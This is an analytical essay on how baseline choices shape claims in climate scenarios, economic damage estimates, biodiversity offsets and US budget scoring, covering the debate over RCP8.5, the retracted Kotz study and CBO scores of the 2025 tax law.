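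A study published alongside the budget estimates that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. This is useful evidence that clean technology has changed the path of emissions, but the estimate also depends on a counterfactual, because it assumes what people would have burned instead.

Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*, compares the new figures with two generations of scenarios. Among the SSP pathways, emissions are closest to SSP2-4.5. They are also slightly above all the main CMIP7 scenarios, which were meant to be more realistic, including the one called High. If an early match were enough to choose a scenario, High would already look too low. Katz-Rosene sensibly gives this little weight, because the margins are very thin and emissions are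 about as close to the lowest of the new scenarios as to the highest. Emissions from one bad fire season can exceed the differences between scenarios in their first years.

### Where was the world heading?

When the CMIP7 organisers dropped SSP5-8.5 in 2026, people argued about whether climate policy deserved the credit. Hausfather, Peters and the climate scientist Piers Forster tried to quantify policy's contribution in an essay that Skeptical Science republished in May. In their calculations, the new Medium scenario, which roughly follows current policies, leads to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, 1.7°C less than under RCP8.5.

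They attribute only 0.7°C of the 1.7°C to progress on policy and technology, because RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome even without climate policy. As a fairer starting point, they averaged the baselines in the database for the IPCC's sixth assessment, which gave about 3.5°C, or 0.7°C more than 2.8°C. The other 1.0°C comes from replacing an extreme baseline with an average one.

They are open about the difficulty. The true counterfactual is unknowable, they write, and the world might have been heading for any point in the range of baselines or outside it. The choice of baseline largely determines the answer:

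| Assumed path without the progress | Warming by 2100 | Reduction, if the world now reaches 2.8°C |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 4.5°C | 1.7°C |
| Average of the sixth-assessment baselines | 3.5°C | 0.7°C |
| The lowest baselines, with emissions close to RCP4.5 | about 2.7°C | None |

The average is sensible for someone with no reason to prefer one baseline over another, but, like the percentile ranking of RCP8.5, it depends on which scenarios modelling teams happened to publish. Burgess and colleagues report that the median baseline in the fifth-assessment database had carbon dioxide emissions closer to RCP8.5 than to any other RCP. Averaging those baselines would probably have made the progress look larger.

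The average could be wrong in either direction. Hausfather, Peters and Forster note that many of the sixth-assessment baselines already include some of the fall in clean energy costs since 2011, which would make 0.7°C an underestimate. But the baselines also make the same assumptions about plentiful coal, and averaging does not remove an error that most of them share. *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, says that only the most optimistic SSP baseline has coal use broadly in line with long-term trends. If that baseline is the right one, the progress is well below 0.7°C. Some of the 0.7°C could also come from incomes growing more slowly than modellers assumed, which few people would call progress.

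The 2.8°C was provisional as well, because the essay used placeholder versions of the CMIP7 scenarios. The final versions came out in July, as Pielke reported in *The Retreat Continues* (2026). *The Quiet Revision, Part Two*, a post on the Australian website dayboro.au, puts warming in the final Medium scenario at 2.98°C, up from 2.85°C in the draft, even though its emissions are lower. If those figures are right, subtracting 2.98 from 3.5 gives progress of only about 0.5°C, but that is probably an underestimate. The warming rose because researchers had recalibrated the simple climate model, and the new calibration would presumably make the old baselines warmer too. A fair comparison would run the old and new scenarios through the same version of the model.

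Hausfather, Peters and Forster also compare their result with estimates from before the 2015 Paris Agreement, when the IEA expected 3.5°C of warming and Climate Action Tracker, a research group, expected 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's projection under current policies has since fallen to 2.6°C. That 1.0°C drop is some support for the essay, but the comparison is narrower because the 2015 projection already included the policies of the time.

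### Pielke's objection

In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, Pielke rejects the idea that policy prevented RCP8.5. He compares the scenario to a projection of his son's height. His son grew from 5 feet at age 12 to 6 feet at 16, and at that rate would have been 9 feet tall at 28. His parents fed him well and took him to the doctor, and he stopped growing at 6 feet 2. Pielke's point is that good care didn't keep his son from reaching 9 feet, because he was never going to be that tall.

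Pielke judges a scenario by whether its assumptions fitted the theory and evidence available when modellers built it. Anyone can apply this test without knowing what happened later, so it avoids the problem of the missing counterfactual. He thinks RCP8.5 failed the test in 2011, mainly because of its assumptions about coal, and that later climate policy doesn't affect this judgment.

This is a strong argument against crediting policy with the full 1.7°C. It has less force against the 0.7°C, because Hausfather, Peters and Forster also say that RCP8.5 was not the baseline. In the analogy, they are asking how tall the boy would have been on a poor diet, and showing that 9 feet was absurd doesn't answer that. Pielke gives no figure in the essay, but in 2023 he wrote in *How Could the IPCC Make an Error this Large?* that RCP4.5 should always have had equal standing with RCP8.5 as a baseline, and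 that emissions under current policies were already below it. Taking RCP4.5 as the baseline leaves little or no progress to explain.

Matthew Burgess, who led the study of the Kaya factors, takes a position between the two in *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?*. Burgess agrees with climate scientists that retiring RCP8.5 shows science updating as it should, but calls it "revisionist history" to say climate policy is the main reason the scenario is implausible.

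Solar power is the hardest part of the disagreement. RCP8.5 assumes that solar panels improve more slowly than they had before 2011. Pielke says their falling cost continued a fifty-year trend, so a good baseline would have included it. Hausfather, Peters and Forster reply that governments helped create the trend, through American research funding in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and later Chinese investment. Both accounts can be true. If they are, extending the trend in a no-policy baseline includes some of the results of policy, while slowing it may leave out improvements that companies would have made anyway.

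## Why do readers take a baseline for the present or for a forecast?

The claim that labels cause readers to mistake a baseline for the present or for a forecast is a reasonable inference from related research, but some versions of it have much better support than others. Researchers could test it directly by showing two groups of people the same graph of future emissions, with the top line labelled "business as usual" for one group and "high emissions, no climate policy" for the other, and asking everyone how likely that line is and whether it includes today's laws. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, or one that tests the word "baseline" or the name of a particular scenario. Researchers have tested other climate vocabulary on large samples, including 5,137 US residents in a study that the USC Price School describes.

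### Reading a scenario graph

*The unseen uncertainties in climate change* (McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti, 2015) reports the closest thing to a direct test, a set of interviews. Interviewers showed 43 people a well-known graph from the IPCC's fourth assessment. A black line for past warming splits into coloured lines, three for emissions scenarios and one for a world in which greenhouse gas concentrations stay at their 2000 level. Shading around the lines shows how much climate models' results differ in each case. The participants included members of parliament, officials, journalists and academics, and three were climate scientists.

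None of the other 40 could clearly separate uncertainty about what people will emit from uncertainty about how the climate will respond. They tended to assume that each coloured line came from a different climate model. Someone who reads the graph that way sees competing forecasts of a single future and misses that the lines differ in their assumptions about society.

These people could read graphs, averaging 0.76 out of 1 on tasks such as reading a temperature off the axis, while the whole sample averaged only 0.29 on understanding what the graph meant. Most of these people could also explain, when the interviewer asked in general terms, at least roughly how a scenario differs from a model, so a glossary might not help much.

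The non-specialists also widely assumed that the lowest line was the best outcome available. That line showed a counterfactual in which concentrations stayed at their 2000 level, which governments could no longer choose. So McMahon and colleagues did observe people mistaking a hypothetical case for a real prospect, though at the bottom of the graph instead of the top.

The mistake didn't always make people more alarmed. Some readers attributed the whole spread of temperatures to model errors and concluded that the science was too uncertain to use. That is nearly the opposite of treating RCP8.5 as a firm forecast, but both mistakes come from overlooking the scenario's assumptions.

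The sample was small and came from people who answered an email, and the study had no second version of the graph for comparison. The interviews therefore can't show whether the colours, the caption or the idea of a scenario caused the trouble. Five years later, Fischer et al. (2020) still described research on how people interpret climate graphs as limited.

Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026), in *The limits of alarm*, randomly showed about 3,000 people in Spain one of six temperature graphs, ending between 1.5°C and 4°C of warming in 2100, and told them that some experts thought temperatures could rise that much. Support for climate policies, and for paying higher taxes to fund them, did not differ significantly between the groups. The same design could test the effect of a scenario's name, but the researchers varied only the temperature. The outcomes they report are also views on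 policy, not beliefs about likelihood, and someone could have taken 4°C for a forecast without changing their views on policy.

There is better evidence that small changes of wording affect how people read a projection. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, participants looked at a graph of sea-level projections and chose an outcome to match a phrase. Most chose a rise outside the range of the models for "unlikely", but they did not often do so for "a small probability". If readers are that sensitive to two ways of expressing low likelihood, the phrase "business as usual" could plausibly affect how they read a projection too.

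Readers also bring their own expectations. *How the public imagines the energy future*, a survey about national energy policy, found that most respondents expected electricity demand to rise, although the official scenario had it falling. It suggests this is because people associate energy with progress and see more and bigger appliances around them. Readers with those expectations might accept a rising emissions baseline as a forecast, whatever its label, because it matches what they already expect.

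### When scientists disagree about the words

The IPCC's distinction between a projection and a forecast, or "prediction", is supposed to prevent this confusion, but some climate scientists mix up the terms themselves. Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch surveyed climate scientists in 2008 and received 373 replies, from about 18% of those invited. In the results, published in 2009, about 29% associated "projection" with the most probable outcome, and about 20% associated "prediction" with a possible one.

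Bray (2013), in *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, repeated the questions five years later and got 28% and 16%. Bray also asked what scientists are more inclined to make from a scenario simulation. About 35% of those with up to five years' experience answered "a prediction", compared with 15% of those with more than fifteen. The figure was 12% among scientists who had been involved with the IPCC and 23% among the rest.

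Bray wondered whether something was lacking in science education. A commenter instead suggested that newcomers use "prediction" as most other sciences do, to mean whatever a hypothesis implies under stated conditions. Roger Pielke Sr., a climate scientist, argued in the same discussion that a projection is just a "what if" prediction. Von Storch replied that the terminology was a matter of agreement, and that separating possible outcomes from probable ones was worthwhile.

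On Pielke Sr.'s usage, a scientist could call a result from RCP8.5 a prediction without believing that the world will follow RCP8.5. So the surveys don't show that many scientists mistake scenarios for forecasts. They are fairly good evidence that scientists disagree about the terms, since two rounds gave similar answers. That disagreement is still a problem for readers, because they can't assume that a result called a "projection" is conditional.

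Verbs can also hide the condition. Another commenter, Demetris Koutsoyiannis, quoted a paper that had counted six uses of "will" in statements about the future climate in the IPCC's 2007 summary. Some of these uses are justified. If every scenario leads to more heatwaves, a scientist can forecast more heatwaves without choosing a scenario. But the size of the increase may depend heavily on the scenario.

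"Business as usual" makes the condition particularly easy to miss. UnHerd's *The great climate change fallacy* (2021) cites a claim from headlines of the time that business as usual "will lead to" a catastrophic collapse of Himalayan glaciers. The claim has no "if" because the condition is its subject. A reader who sees governments carrying on much as before will reasonably think the condition is already met. "If countries had no climate policies and burned far more coal, the glaciers would collapse" is clumsier, but a reader could check its condition against the news.

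### A preference for the status quo

Psychologists and economists have a large literature on status quo bias, the tendency to stick with an existing arrangement. The experiments didn't measure whether people confuse baselines with the present, so they don't show that the bias explains this confusion.

For the original study, *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. One question asked students to choose how to invest an inheritance, with options such as shares in a moderately risky company and government bonds. Each student saw only one of two versions. Some read that the inheritance was in cash, and others read that much of it was already in one of the investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing.

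Pooling the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the effect in two equations. If *N* is the share of students who choose an option when nothing marks it as the existing arrangement, then:

*share choosing it when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × N*

*share choosing it when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × N*

If two options would otherwise be equally popular, about 59% of the students therefore choose the status quo and 41% the alternative. With four equally popular options, about 38% choose the status quo and about 21% choose each of the others. The difference between the two positions was statistically significant at the 10% level in only 31 of 54 comparisons. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a later replication with samples of 311 and 316 American participants, found strong support for the bias in three of the four decisions it repeated, but not in the fourth, a choice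 of car colour.

This is good evidence about what people choose. But a student who keeps the inherited shares hasn't predicted what they will be worth in ten years, and someone can be attached to present policy while understanding that emissions will change under it. Using the bias to explain the misreading is also circular, since the bias affects a baseline only if the reader already regards the baseline as the status quo. The bias may explain what happens after the misreading. Once officials regard a no-new-policy future as normal, they probably demand more justification for leaving it than for staying in it.

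In one more relevant question, students played a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and nearby farms during a drought. They read how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. When that figure was 100,000 acre-feet, students gave the town 153,000 on average. When it was 200,000 they gave 183,000, and when it was 300,000 they gave 200,000. The past figure clearly pulled their judgments towards it. If today's emissions affect estimates of future emissions in the same way, readers would imagine a baseline that stays too close to the present. That is a guess, because the students were deciding what ought to happen, and they may have assumed that the previous commissioner knew something relevant.

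### Imagined futures seem likelier

A separate line of research concerns beliefs about the future. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then gave him a better chance than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its season record did not differ. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it made no difference in either experiment.

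Carroll thought the imagined event seemed more likely because it came to mind more easily. Derek Koehler reviewed this and similar research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed instead that people explain or imagine a possibility by temporarily assuming it is true and seeing how well the evidence fits. Meanwhile, they pay less attention to the alternatives and become more confident in the possibility, and some of that added confidence remains afterwards. Koehler argued that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true should have this effect.

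To read a baseline scenario, people have to accept a storyline and follow its consequences, which the RCP8.5 paper follows to 2100. Someone who has spent years modelling floods under that scenario might well find it more believable than someone who has only seen its name. This is the best-supported psychological explanation for why readers mistake a baseline for a forecast, but it doesn't explain why anyone would take a baseline for the present.

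The idea that imagining a future makes it seem likelier does not fully explain why readers favour the baseline. Readers of a mitigation scenario should come to believe in that too, but people rarely complain that the public is overconfident about RCP2.6. Something else must favour the baseline, perhaps its label or how often researchers used RCP8.5. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether a report that describes only one no-policy future misleads people more than a report that describes three in equal detail, as the idea predicts. Psychologists have tried a similar remedy outside climate research, asking people to explain several possible outcomes instead of one.

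### The "standard run" of *The Limits to Growth*

An older case shows how a scenario's name can stay in use after its authors' explanations are forgotten. In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at MIT published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model to follow world population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources from 1900 to 2100. Their first simulation, which they called the "standard run", assumes no major change in the physical, economic and social relationships that had governed world development until then. Industry and population grow until resources become scarce and expensive. Industrial output then falls, food and medical services decline, and population falls as death rates rise.

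The run was the standard with which the team compared others, including runs with more resources, less pollution or a stable population. They said their results were predictions only in the most limited sense. They left the vertical scales off their graphs and kept the dates vague so that readers would look at the shape of the curves rather than particular values.

The rules stay the same throughout the standard run, but the levels change enormously and the trends reverse. A reader who takes "standard" to mean that the present continues has therefore misunderstood the main result, which is that the present can't continue under those rules.

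Mistaking the run for a forecast is more understandable than mistaking it for the present. *The Limits to Growth* said that if current growth trends continued unchanged, the "most probable result" would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline. That probability applies only if the trends continue, but many readers would have expected them to, so for those readers the sentence amounts to a forecast.

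Graham Turner's *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (2008) described the standard run as a business-as-usual scenario and found that it matched data from 1970 to 2000 better than two alternatives did. But the standard run mostly shows growth in those years, so the comparison could not test the later collapse. The same problem arises in the argument over whether RCP8.5 "tracks" emissions.

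In 2021 Gaya Herrington updated the comparison with four scenarios, two of them labelled "business as usual". The data fitted two of the four about equally well: the second business-as-usual scenario, which assumes twice the original resources and ends in collapse, and one that assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. Herrington concluded that growth could stop within a decade or so, but that the comparison did not show whether a collapse would follow. Vice reported in its headline that MIT had predicted in 1972 that society would collapse this century, and that new research showed the world was on schedule.

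That is a clear example of a journalist turning a scenario into a prediction. But it is weak evidence that the label caused the error, because "society will collapse" makes a better headline than "two of four scenarios fit the data" whatever the scenarios are called.

### Nineteen percent less than what?

Readers can also mistake a baseline for the present without seeing the baseline, when they read a percentage measured from its future level as a change from today.

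Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), in *The economic commitment of climate change*, estimated that warming would leave average income 19% lower by the middle of the century than in a baseline without climate damage, regardless of emissions in the meantime. They mentioned this baseline in their abstract. They did not estimate that people would be 19% poorer than in 2024.

The effect of a 19% reduction on living standards depends on how fast incomes would otherwise have grown. The table takes the world average income of $12,500 used earlier, projects it 25 years ahead and reduces the result by 19%.

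| Income growth per year without climate damage | Income after 25 years without damage | Income after 25 years with a 19% loss | Change from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $14,200 | $11,500 | 8% lower |
| 1.0% | $16,000 | $13,000 | 4% higher |
| 1.5% | $18,100 | $14,700 | 18% higher |
| 2.0% | $20,500 | $16,600 | 33% higher |

People end up poorer than today only if underlying growth is below about 0.85% a year. That is slow for the world as a whole, but some countries have grown more slowly for decades, and a loss of this size could leave them poorer than today. Even in the third row, the average person loses $3,400 a year, which is a large loss despite rising incomes.

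Those who repeated the number often left out the baseline, starting with the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), where the study was done. PIK's press release, which is linked from its *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised*, described the world economy in its headline as "already committed to income reduction of 19%". *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* described the world economy as on track to "an income reduction of 11–29% by 2050". *4Ps framework*, an article for health professionals, gave the loss as $38 trillion a year and went on to discuss economic collapse.

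Kotz and colleagues also gave an estimate for 2100. Woodward and Ballard (2025) wrote in the Wall Street Journal's *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* that the study had projected that world output "would decline 62% by 2100". The Washington Free Beacon's *Apocalypse Not* used the verb "slash". Most readers will picture an economy a little over a third the size of today's. But if income per person would otherwise have grown by 1.5% a year, it would have tripled by 2100. A 62% loss from that level would leave people about 16% richer than they are now.

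Both articles were about the study's retraction, which had nothing to do with the baseline. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999 used the wrong exchange rate, which created a false jump in the data. The study also understated its uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as more independent than they are. After corrections, the loss by mid-century was 17%, with a likely range of 6 to 31% instead of 11 to 29%. The effect on 2100 was much larger, as leaving out Uzbekistan reduced the 62% to 23%, according to Woodward and Ballard. *Nature* decided the changes went beyond a correction, and the authors withdrew the paper on 3 December 2025, as PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) reports. By then, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central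 Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025), it had become a standard reference.

The philosopher Joseph Heath collects similar cases in *Highbrow climate misinformation*. He discusses a paper by the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig, whose introduction describes "a precipitous decline in output of 46% by 2100". They explain only on page 39 that output is 46% below what it would have been without climate change. A Canadian newspaper reported that climate change would cut the world economy by a third. David Wallace-Wells, writing about another study, told readers to start by imagining today's world with an economy half as big.

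Heath makes a slip that shows how easy it is to misread these percentages. Bilal and Känzig put the loss in 2050 at 19%, coincidentally the same figure as in the Potsdam study. Heath assumes that the economy will double by 2050 despite this loss, and says that it would have grown by 119% without climate change. But the 19% is a share of the larger economy that would exist without climate change. If today's economy is 100 and the 2050 economy is 200, which is 19% below the baseline, then the baseline is 200 ÷ 0.81, or about 247, and growth without climate change would have been about 147%.

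Heath does find one article that explains the losses correctly. It states that they are relative to a hypothetical baseline, and adds in a footnote that the economy grows considerably even under the worst damage estimate. The footnote is probably more useful, since "relative to baseline" means little to a reader who doesn't know that the baseline is rising.

All this shows that writers drop the baseline, but it doesn't show what their readers believe. Heath says the misunderstanding is very common, even among professors, but he relies mostly on his own experience at conferences. A survey by Bilén, Sundemo and colleagues (2026), in *Misperceptions, Climate Change, and Policy Support*, should provide better evidence. They asked more than 10,000 American adults what IPCC projections imply for population and income in 2100, and they call people "doomers" if they expect worse climate impacts together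 with a large fall in population or income. They are also running a randomised experiment to test whether correct information changes people's attitudes.

The work is still at an early stage, and even the final results may not show where the beliefs came from. A person can expect incomes to collapse because they misread a percentage, watched a film, or thought the question through and decided that the economists are wrong.

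### No net loss of a shrinking forest

Conservation policy has the same problem with a falling baseline. Many governments let a company destroy habitat if it protects or restores habitat elsewhere, so that there is "no net loss" of biodiversity. Most people would take that to mean there will be as much habitat afterwards as there is now.

Suppose a district has 200 hectares of woodland, and a mining company wants to clear 50 hectares that nobody would otherwise touch. The other 150 hectares have no protection, and officials assume that farmers will clear 2% of what remains there each year, leaving about 100 hectares after 20 years. The company pays to protect all 150 hectares and gets credit for saving 50, as many as it clears.

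Without the deal, the district would have had 150 hectares of woodland after 20 years, made up of the 50 that the company wanted and the 100 that the farmers would have left. The deal leaves it with the same area, so there is no net loss against the baseline, even though the district has lost a quarter of its woodland.

The company benefits from a steep baseline. If officials assumed that farmers cleared 4.2% a year, protecting 87 hectares would be enough to earn the same credit. If farmers really clear only 0.4% a year, the district would have kept 188 hectares without the original deal. In that case the policy has caused a loss of 38 hectares, and officials have recorded no loss.

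Those rates are realistic. In *Locking in loss* (2015), Martine Maron and colleagues examined offset policies across Australia and found that some implied a background decline of as much as 4.2% a year. On average, the assumed declines were more than five times as steep as recent losses of woody vegetation. Few of the policies stated the baseline openly, so readers of the rest had to work it out from the rules for calculating credits. *The many meanings of no net loss in environmental policy* (2018), also by Maron and colleagues, looked at similar goals in many countries and found that they often do not specify what the loss is measured against.

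The wording is enough to explain why the public misreads a promise of "no net loss". People ordinarily take the phrase as a comparison with the present, but the policy uses a different, unstated comparison.

### Cuts that are increases

In budget arguments, both sides usually know about the baseline, and each picks the comparison that suits it. Suppose a government spends $100 billion on health care this year, and its budget office projects $150 billion in ten years under current rules. A new bill would reduce that to $130 billion. Opponents compare the bill with the projection and call it a $20 billion cut, while supporters compare it with this year's spending and call it a 30% increase.

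Neither figure shows how spending on each patient will change. If prices rise by 2% a year, $130 billion in ten years will buy about 7% more than $100 billion does today. If there are also 15% more patients by then, the government will be spending about 7% less on each of them in real terms. The opponents would then be right that patients face a cut, even compared with today, but the $20 billion they quote is a poor measure of its size.

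In 1995, Republicans in Congress proposed to spend $270 billion less over seven years on Medicare, the health programme for older people, than the baseline projected. Democrats attacked this as a cut, and Republicans answered that spending per person would still rise from about $4,800 a year to $6,700. Whether that 40% rise would have paid for the same care depended on how fast the cost of treating older patients would rise, which also had to be projected.

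## How much does the baseline change the measured effect of a policy?

Changing the baseline can make the same climate policy look four times as valuable. It can also turn a law that adds trillions of dollars to a government's deficits into one that reduces them. Analysts measure the benefit of a climate policy by subtraction:

*benefit = damage in the baseline − damage with the policy*

They measure its cost in much the same way, by comparing what people spend on energy, transport and so on in the two futures:

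*cost = spending with the policy − spending in the baseline*

Pielke and Ritchie think that cost-benefit analysis made climate research rely more on baselines. The analysis requires a baseline because it calculates both costs and benefits as differences from one.

### Four times the benefit

Economists often assume that climate damage grows with the square of warming:

*damage = k × T²*

Here *T* is warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius, and *k* is the share of world income lost at one degree. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (Agarwala and Tol, 2026) lists several published values of *k*. One, from the economists Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus, is 0.35%, which implies a loss of 1.4% of world income at 2°C (0.35% × 2²).

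Suppose a policy holds warming to 2°C. The table shows its benefit relative to an extreme no-policy baseline, an average no-policy baseline and a scenario close to current policies.

| Warming in the baseline | Income lost in the baseline | Loss avoided by holding warming to 2°C | Avoided loss compared with the bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7°C | 7.7% | 6.3% | 4.1 times |
| 3.5°C | 4.3% | 2.9% | 1.9 times |
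| 2.9°C | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1 |

The ratios in the last column don't depend on the value of *k*, but they do depend on the assumption that damage grows with the square of warming. If damage grew in a straight line with warming, the ratios would be 3 to 1.7 to 1. If it grew with the cube, they would be 5.8 to 2.1 to 1. When Agarwala and Tol fitted different curves to published damage estimates, a straight line matched them nearly as well as a quadratic, so the evidence doesn't settle how much an extreme baseline exaggerates the benefit.

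The table also assumes that income and population are the same in every row, which is not true of RCP8.5 and RCP4.5.

### The cost rises too

A higher baseline also raises the estimated cost of reaching 2°C. There are more emissions to cut, and the last tonnes usually cost more than the first because governments and companies start with the cheapest. The estimate also depends on why baseline emissions are high. Renewable energy stays expensive in RCP8.5, so a modeller who starts from that scenario has more coal power to replace and more expensive equipment to replace it with.

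The net effect could therefore go either way. For example, suppose the cost of the policy grows with the square of the warming it avoids. The next table uses two invented costs for avoiding one degree, 0.5% of world income if cutting emissions is cheap and 1% if it is expensive.

| Warming in the baseline | Loss avoided | Cost if cuts are cheap | Net benefit | Cost if cuts are expensive | Net benefit |
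|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7°C | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 7.3% | −1.0% |
| 3.5°C | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 2.9°C | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

If emissions cuts are cheap, the policy looks best against the highest baseline. If they are expensive, the policy looks like a mistake against that baseline but worthwhile against the two lower ones. So someone who picks an extreme baseline to strengthen the case for climate policy may weaken it instead. The calculation is also too simple because it treats costs and benefits as if they came in the same year. Most of the costs come decades before the benefits, so the result depends heavily on how much weight an economist gives to the future.

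Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2020), in *The appropriate use of reference scenarios in mitigation analysis*, focus on costs. Modellers usually leave climate damage out of their scenarios, so an analyst who compares a mitigation scenario with a no-policy baseline counts the cost of cutting emissions but not the damage those cuts prevent. Governments had also adopted more than 1,200 climate laws and policies by 2017, so they have already accepted part of the cost measured from a no-policy baseline.

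Grant and colleagues conclude that these baselines exaggerate the cost of cutting emissions and could make governments less willing to do it. The reasoning is sound for the many studies that report only costs. But they didn't use model runs to make the argument, so they can't say how large the exaggeration is. In a study that also reports benefits, the same baseline would exaggerate both the costs and the benefits.

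They recommend choosing a reference scenario that suits the question. Britain has a legal target of net-zero emissions by 2050, so its officials mainly need to compare ways of reaching it. If one route needs £20 billion more investment than another, it also helps to know that both need about £200 billion more than current policies would. A no-policy baseline adds nothing useful to that comparison. A country that is revising its climate pledge should compare the new pledge with the old one.

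The UN's 2019 Emissions Gap Report used a no-policy baseline to estimate that policies then in force would reduce emissions in 2030 by only about 4 billion tonnes. Grant and colleagues would keep baselines to measure the effects of policies but drop the phrase "business as usual", because every plausible future includes large disruption from climate policy or climate change.

### The price of one more tonne

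Governments often have to value small changes in emissions, such as those caused by a rule on refrigerators. For this, economists calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from emitting one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, expressed in today's money.

Under the formula above, the extra damage from a little more warming is proportional to *T*. A tonne of emissions therefore does about 1.6 times as much harm in a world heading for 4.7°C as in one heading for 2.9°C, much less than the fourfold difference for the whole policy. A baseline also includes a path for incomes, which can matter more than the temperature. A richer world has more to lose, but its people can protect themselves better, and economists give less weight to losses that fall on richer people.

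Agarwala and Tol calculated the social cost of carbon under ten scenarios. It was lowest under SSP5, at $3.98 per tonne of carbon in 2005 dollars, and highest under A2, the old storyline behind RCP8.5, at $7.87. SSP5 has the lowest value despite very fast warming because its incomes also grow very fast. Their model assumes that a country that becomes twice as rich loses about 22% less of its income to the same warming, and under SSP5 this outweighs the effect of the faster warming. All of their values are low compared with the rest of the literature, mostly because of this assumption.

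The order reverses in *Economic consequences of the spatial and temporal variability of climate change* (2023). With a discount rate of 3% a year, its basic estimates are about $95 a tonne under SSP5-8.5, $44 under SSP2-4.5 and $35 under SSP3-7.0. The discount rate, the annual rate at which economists reduce the value of future losses, is the same here for every scenario. Fast growth in SSP5 therefore makes the economy larger without making its losses count for less, which probably explains much of the disagreement with Agarwala and Tol. Temperature alone doesn't explain the estimates, because an extra tonne costs less under SSP3-7.0 than under SSP2-4.5 even though the world warms more. This is presumably because people in SSP3 are poorer and have less income to lose.

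Marten (2014), in *The Role of Scenario Uncertainty in Estimating the Benefits of Carbon Mitigation*, studied the discounting effect more directly. Marten, an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, replaced a single baseline with a library of 400 model runs that had different growth rates, populations and technologies. The discount rate followed a standard formula:

*discount rate = ρ + η × g*

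In this formula, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, *ρ* is how much less people care about the future simply because it is later, and *η* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1% and *η* at 1.5, growth of 2% a year gives a discount rate of 4%, and growth of 1% gives 2.5%. A loss of $100 in a hundred years is then worth about $2 today with 2% growth and $8.50 with 1% growth.

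If both worlds are equally likely, the average is about $5.20. A single baseline with the average growth rate of 1.5% would give only $4.10. The slow-growing world raises the average because losses there fall on poorer people. In Marten's results, allowing for uncertain baselines raised the social cost of carbon from $7 to $9 with these values of *ρ* and *η*. With a constant discount rate of 3%, it stayed at $11.

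Other choices can matter more than the baseline in these calculations. Uncertainty about the damage formula more than doubled Marten's estimates. Agarwala and Tol report that the US government reduced its official figure from $43 to between $3 and $5 a tonne during President Trump's first term by counting only damage inside the United States and raising the discount rate. No change of scenario in their own results has nearly as large an effect.

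Until then, US officials had averaged across baselines. According to Marten, the official estimates of 2010 and 2013 gave a 20% weight to each of four business-as-usual runs and to a fifth run in which governments stabilised greenhouse gas concentrations. Emissions in the fifth run were below the 95% range in Marten's library, so the officials had given a 20% weight to a future that was very unlikely according to the library.

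### A tax law that costs $3.4 trillion or saves $366 billion

As with the vote on the temporary fuel duty, the measured effect of a US tax law passed in 2025 depends heavily on whether the baseline assumes that temporary policies expire. Congress had cut income taxes in 2017 and scheduled many of the cuts to end after 2025. Brookings' *What are budget baselines* distinguishes a current-law baseline, in which temporary provisions expire on schedule and taxes rise in 2026, from a current-policy baseline, in which Congress extends them. Simply extending the 2017 cuts would add about $4 trillion to deficits by 2034 on a current-law baseline, and nothing on a current-policy baseline.

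President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 4 July 2025. It made most of the expiring tax cuts permanent, added others, and reduced spending on health care and food aid. Using current law as the baseline, CBO (2025) estimated that the Act would increase deficits by $3,394 billion from 2025 to 2034, with $4.5 trillion less revenue and $1.1 trillion less spending. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) reported that CBO also scored the Act against current policy and found that it would reduce deficits by $366 billion.

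The two estimates describe the same taxes and spending but differ by about $3.8 trillion, roughly the cost of extending the 2017 tax cuts. For the Senate's version of the bill, CBO (2025) explains that congressional tax analysts estimated the cost of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 law, and that the alternative baseline already included that cost.

The Senate's version would have reduced deficits by $508 billion on a current-policy baseline. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* explains that the bill would add about $500 billion less than extending all the expiring cuts. That is a fair description, but most people would not take it to mean that the bill "reduces deficits by $508 billion." Fortune (2025) got the sign wrong and reported the same figure as a cost.

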